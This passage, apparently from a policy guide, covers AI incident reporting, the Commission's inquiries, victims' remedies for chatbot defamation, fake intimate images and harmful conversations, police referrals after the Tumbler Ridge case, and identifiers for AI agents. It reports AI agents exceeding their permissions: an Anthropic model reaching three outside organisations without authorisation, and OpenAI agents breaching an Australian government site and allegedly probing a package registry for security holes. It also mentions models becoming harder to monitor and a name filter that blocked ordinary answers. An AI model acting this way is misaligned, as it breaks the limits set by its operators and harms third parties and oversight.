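Hennis also explains why a company might report when it isn't sure it has to. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so filing one is less risky. The Code also says companies should track near misses, which the Act never mentions, and reassess their safety measures in response. The wiki could reasonably have gone into such a record, but the AI Office wouldn't see the record unless the company shared it.

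### The Commission's questions

A report allows the Commission to request more information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

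In November the Commission followed up by asking the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The first of those questions suggests that the reporting rules are not working as intended, since the Commission would otherwise already have a fairly good idea of the number of incidents.

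### What outsiders can do when a company stays silent

**Employees** often know about an incident long before anyone else. Mätzler reports that the AI Office now has a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. The EU's whistleblower directive protects employees and contractors who report breaches of the AI Act from dismissal and other retaliation. They can report to an authority without telling their employer first. Going to the press is riskier because the directive generally protects them only if the authorities have failed to act or there is an imminent danger to the public.

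California's SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees who work on safety risks, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law also requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public. This is useful because the person who notices an incident may have no connection to the developer.

**Researchers** can report flaws before anyone suffers harm. The RubyGems incident came to light because independent security researchers published their findings. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for exploitable security holes. The AI Office contacted OpenAI even though the Office had received no formal report. Publishing the findings got a regulator's attention but didn't settle what had happened, because OpenAI held most of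 the records.

A good flaw report lists the affected version of the system, the steps to reproduce the problem and the people it might harm. Writing one doesn't always take technical skill. A debt adviser who found five clients with strangers' debts on their files could tell the credit bureau, the lender and the model's provider that entries matched without an address seem unreliable. However, the companies generally wouldn't have to reply. Researchers who test a model without permission may break the company's terms of use. Many therefore want a "safe harbour", a promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith.

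Public databases collect incidents that companies may never report. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, whose editors check it and group related accounts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers cases from news stories. The Commission wants reporting under Article 73 to be consistent with the OECD's work.

These databases can help a lawyer or journalist find out whether a system has harmed other people, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. Both depend heavily on press coverage, so they will include a famous company's security breach but probably not a loan refused over someone else's furniture. They also can't make a company hand over its logs, so a victim who wants an investigation should complain to an authority as well.

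### Whether victims learn about a report

Neither Article 73 nor Article 55 requires the company or the authority to tell a victim that a report exists. This omission is hard to justify, since the Code requires the company to identify the victim or affected group in its first report. The AI Office could therefore know that a model had harmed someone who still thought the harm was an accident.

California's reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but it will contain only anonymous, combined figures, so a victim couldn't find her own case in it.

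Data protection law does better when an incident exposes personal data and creates a high risk for the people concerned, because the GDPR then requires the organisation to tell them without undue delay. This would help someone whose medical records had leaked, but not the family of the man whose call the ambulance software assessed incorrectly, because that error didn't expose his data.

Even governments can learn of incidents late. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that one of its agents had breached a government website with Medicare statistics, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A rule that allows incomplete first reports is meant to prevent this delay, but the EU's version benefits only the regulator.

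There are some good reasons for confidentiality. First reports can be wrong, and they may describe a security hole the company has not yet closed. Companies might also write less candidly if every report went straight to the victim's lawyer. These reasons justify withholding some details, or delaying them for a few weeks, but they don't justify leaving the man's widow unaware that the provider suspects its software.

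If the victim knew, she could ask for the call log before the control room deleted it. She might also sue under the new Product Liability Directive, if it covers that version of the software, and ask the court to order the provider to disclose its report. The Commission could help by adding one line to both templates asking when the company told the victim or, if it did not, why.

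## Harms from chatbots, generated content and AI agents

A loan applicant who is turned down knows which company refused her and can ask it to reconsider. If a chatbot falsely tells a stranger that she is a convicted thief, there is no decision to reconsider, and she may not learn of it until a friend mentions it. She then has to find out who can stop the harm or compensate her for it.

| Harm | Record to keep | Where to complain | Deadline | Possible remedy |
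|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement about a person | Exact question, full answer, date, model, and who believed it | Chatbot provider, then a data protection authority or court | GDPR reply within a month, or three if complex; one year to sue for defamation in California and England | Correction, a block on the output, sometimes damages |
| Fake intimate image | Web address, date and time of the removal request | Platform that shows it; police; in the EU, also the AI Act authority | Removal within 48 hours in the US | Removal; prosecution of the person who posted it |
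| Harmful conversation | Complete chat with times, account settings | Provider, then a court | Generally two years to sue over injury or death in California | Damages, changes to the chatbot |
| Loss caused by someone's agent | Server logs, messages, payment records | The agent's provider or user, if known | No special deadline | Refund or compensation |

### False statements about a person

In 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer falsely described him as a man who had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. It also named his home town correctly, which made the false claims easier to believe. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority on his behalf. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model.

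Article 16 of the GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. Article 17 lets them have data deleted in some circumstances, for example when an organisation has no lawful reason to keep it. Anyone who makes such a request should include the exact question they asked the chatbot and the answer it gave, because the same question may produce a different answer the next day.

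OpenAI has invited correction requests in its privacy policy but warned that it may be unable to fix every error. In that case, people can ask it to remove their information from ChatGPT's output. Removal may be enough for a private person, but a dentist whose patients look her up would probably prefer a correction.

### Why correcting one answer may not correct the model

A credit bureau employee can delete the entry for the furniture shop's debt, but a language model has no such entry for Holmen's supposed crime. Training sets billions of numbers, called weights, which together determine which words are likely to follow others. Together they can also produce a false claim, even if nobody ever published it, so there may be no single place to correct it.

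Providers therefore often try to prevent the false claim without changing the model's weights. They can connect the model to a web search, so that its answers draw on current pages, or add a filter that stops an answer when a certain name appears. The claim may still return when the search is off, or when someone uses another company's app that runs on the same model.

Filters can also block too much. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answers at certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom earlier answers had wrongly described as guilty of bribery that he had reported. The filter also blocked answers that named anyone else called Brian Hood.

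Further training changes the model's weights, but it may correct the answer to one wording of a question and not to others. Retraining the whole model for each complaint is far too expensive, and leaving a false article out of the training data wouldn't help if the data never contained one.

A complainant can reasonably ask how the provider tested its correction. If the model still produces the false claim in 5% of answers, a test of ten questions has about a 60% chance of missing it. Asking sixty questions in separate conversations lowers that chance to about 5%.

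Regulators disagree about whether the right to correction extends to a model's weights. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model contains no personal data, so people have rights only over a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection Board concluded later that year that whether a model contains personal data varies by model and depends partly on how likely it is that someone could extract such data from it. If Hamburg is right, Holmen could demand only a reliable filter.

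### Defamation claims

Early defamation claims have had mixed results. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT summarized a lawsuit for a journalist and falsely stated that it accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because the journalist had not believed the summary, ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he had suffered any loss.

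Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. He said he had told Meta about the error months earlier. The company settled that August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in AI. In September 2025, a Hamburg court issued a preliminary order that barred xAI from repeating a false claim its chatbot, Grok, had made about a campaign group's funding.

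A settlement sets no precedent, and three cases are too few to predict the next one, but they suggest two things that would help a claimant. The first is proof that someone believed the false statement and acted on it, such as an email from a client who cancelled. The second is having told the provider about the error, because the company then can't plead ignorance if the false statement appears again. In the United States, it is unsettled whether Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for users' posts, also covers what a company's own chatbot writes.

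### The Take It Down Act

Under the Take It Down Act, a US law from May 2025, a student who finds a fake nude image of herself on a forum can send the forum a signed removal request. The request must identify the image, state that she did not consent to its publication, and give her contact details. She doesn't have to prove who made the image. Within 48 hours, the forum must remove the image and any identical copies it knows of. The law covers real images as well as ones that people make or alter with AI.

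The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal rules on 19 May 2026. The FTC (2026) suggests that platforms give each request a number and send status updates. The student should keep that number and note the time of her request, because she may have to show when the 48 hours began. If the forum does nothing, she can report it through a dedicated FTC website, and the forum risks a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation.

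She doesn't receive that money, and the Act doesn't let her sue the forum. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that the person who posted the image can face criminal penalties. State removal laws still apply, according to the National Law Review.

The duty to remove identical copies may not cover a cropped version or a new fake. The FTC has advised companies to use hashing, which turns an image into a short code so that software can recognise it when someone uploads it again. Some kinds of hashing can still match an image after small changes, but none would match a completely new image of the same person.

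The Act doesn't require platforms to let the person who posted an image object to its removal. With 48 hours to decide and a large penalty for being wrong, a platform has good reason to delete first, so someone could get a lawful photograph removed by making a false request. Letting the poster appeal quickly while the image stays offline would reduce this risk without exposing victims for longer.

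### The EU ban on intimate-image apps

The Take It Down Act applies to the forum, but not to the app that made the fake. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

For providers, the European Union's amending regulation limits the ban to two kinds of system. The first is designed to make such material, as "nudifier" apps are. The second has another purpose, but people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Safeguards could include filters, training the model to refuse, and a way to report misuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make this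 material, so accidental results don't count.

The provider's safeguards must also correct misuse that people report. A provider that left the same loophole open after a victim's report would struggle to argue that its safeguards were adequate. But a victim usually has only the image and doesn't know which app made it. The Act's separate labelling rule requires a machine-readable mark showing that content is artificial, but the mark doesn't have to identify the app.

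If she finds out, she can complain to the market surveillance authority, or to the European Commission if the generator is part of a very large online platform. Neither has a deadline for helping her, and the ban contains no removal procedure, so she also has to ask the platform under the Digital Services Act to take the image down.

The ban may not apply to the person who made the image either. The AI Act doesn't count someone who uses an app privately as a deployer, so any case against a classmate who makes a fake at home would have to rely on national criminal or privacy law, which the Act leaves in place.

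### When a chatbot must direct someone to crisis help

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service. *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), the text in AGORA's database of AI laws, forbids operators to run a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline.

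If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to software and should take a break.

The operator has to publish details of its protocol, so a family can compare them with what happened in the chat. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. They need the complete conversation to do this, because a screenshot of the worst message wouldn't show whether a referral came before or after it. Parents who can't access a dead child's account would probably need a court order to get the chats from the company.

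From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they made. This figure could mislead, because it can make referrals look successful even when the user came to harm. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. When his parents sued, OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents alleged that it had also given him information about suicide methods.

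A California court has since combined a number of mental health cases about ChatGPT into a single proceeding, according to OpenAI. There have also been nearly 100 chatbot bills in US states this year, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

### When a provider tells family or police

SB 243 doesn't require an operator to contact anyone except the user. Companies largely decide for themselves when to contact someone else. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company decides this for ChatGPT. Software flags a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

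Users who may harm themselves see local crisis resources. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the company may alert the parent to signs of acute distress, but it doesn't show them the chats. In April 2026 it was also planning to let adults name a trusted contact.

In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account that its software had flagged and its staff had reviewed, but it did not tell the police. Police allege that about eight months later the 18-year-old user killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in one of Canada's worst mass shootings (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

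In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote that reviewers had not seen "credible and imminent planning". The company has since loosened its test, which no longer requires a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. It would refer the same account today. O'Leary also disclosed that the user had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the suspect's name became public.

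*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) notes that American and Canadian law allow companies to give user data to the authorities in an emergency but don't require it. British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI in September 2026, arguing that it should have warned the police. No court has yet applied a duty to warn the police to an AI company, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026).

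### Whether companies should report more

Tumbler Ridge illustrates the case for reporting. A chatbot company may be the only one that knows about a user's plan. Banning the user doesn't warn anybody, and the user can open another account, as happened there.

One argument against reporting chatbot users to the police is that most of those reported could be harmless. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and 100 of them are planning an attack. Its software flags 90 of these and one in every thousand other users, which is about 100,000 people. Reviewers then clear 99% of the innocent people flagged and pass on 80 of the 90 real cases. The police receive about 1,080 names, and about 1,000 of them belong to harmless people, perhaps novelists or people with intrusive thoughts.

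A visit from armed police can be dangerous, especially for someone in a mental health crisis. People may also stop confiding in a chatbot that could report them, including some it might have persuaded to get help. Al-Sibai reported for the website Futurism that many users were furious when they learned that OpenAI scans chats and may call the police.

The real error rates are unknown. OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but its announcement gave no breakdown by place or outcome (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026) and no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). The company plans to publish its first report on this work in early 2027. The most useful number in it would be the share of referrals in which the police found a real threat.

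Reporting imminent threats to other people seems justified even if many referrals are mistaken, because the harm is so severe. The case for reporting vaguer signs is much weaker without knowing how many referrals are mistaken. Someone whom OpenAI wrongly reports also has little recourse with the company. Users can appeal a ban, but the April policy doesn't mention telling people about a referral or letting them dispute it. The company could at least record its reasons for a referral, tell the person once doing so no longer endangers anyone, and send the police a correction if it was wrong.

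### When nobody knows whose agent it was

An AI agent takes actions for its user, such as booking travel or buying goods. Suppose an agent trying to buy concert tickets sends a small theatre's website thousands of requests a minute. The site goes down for an evening, and the theatre loses €3,000 in sales. Its server log shows an internet address that belongs to a cloud company, but not who made the agent or who sent it. The cloud company will probably not reveal its customer without a court order, which could cost more than the theatre lost.

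Contesting a harm is much simpler when the victim knows whom to blame. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and he kept a screenshot. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and awarded him about C$800. The theatre might have an equally good claim but nobody to send it to. The German wiki that OpenAI's agents filled with messages had a similar problem until researchers publicly linked the messages to OpenAI.

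In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed that agents carry identifiers and that someone keep logs of what they do. A later paper by Chan and others, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), adds ways to tie an agent to a legally responsible person or company, and to report incidents. An agent that followed these ideas might leave this in the theatre's log:

> Northway Assistants operates this agent, number 7F-2291, for a private customer. To stop the agent or report damage, contact our incident desk and quote this number. We keep a record of this visit for 12 months.

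That evening, the theatre needs Northway to stop the agent and save the activity log, but it doesn't need the customer's name. The log should show what the customer asked for and approved, each action with its time, and any warnings from the website. If the customer wrote "keep trying every second until you get tickets", the theatre may have a claim against them. If the agent ignored the site's error messages because of a fault in Northway's software, the theatre would have a better claim against Northway. A court could order Northway to name the customer if necessary, so the identifier wouldn't have to reveal the identity of everyone who uses an agent.

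Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests, which lets a website confirm that they came from OpenAI. Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 for communication between agents, uses "agent cards" that describe what an agent can do and can name its provider. Neither shows a third party which user sent the agent. The signatures also help only websites that check or save them.

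There has been less progress on contact points and logs. The AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems, which would rarely include an agent that buys tickets. Since August 2026 it has also required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The theatre's box office would then know that the caller is a machine, but not whose machine it is. Many companies keep logs for their own purposes, but the theatre has no general right to see them without going to court.

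Identifiers will help most with agents from established companies, whose users mostly cause damage by accident. Someone who runs a downloadable model to attack websites can leave the identifier out. Websites could respond by refusing agents without identifiers, though this would also shut out small developers and might give the largest providers control over whose agents can use the web.
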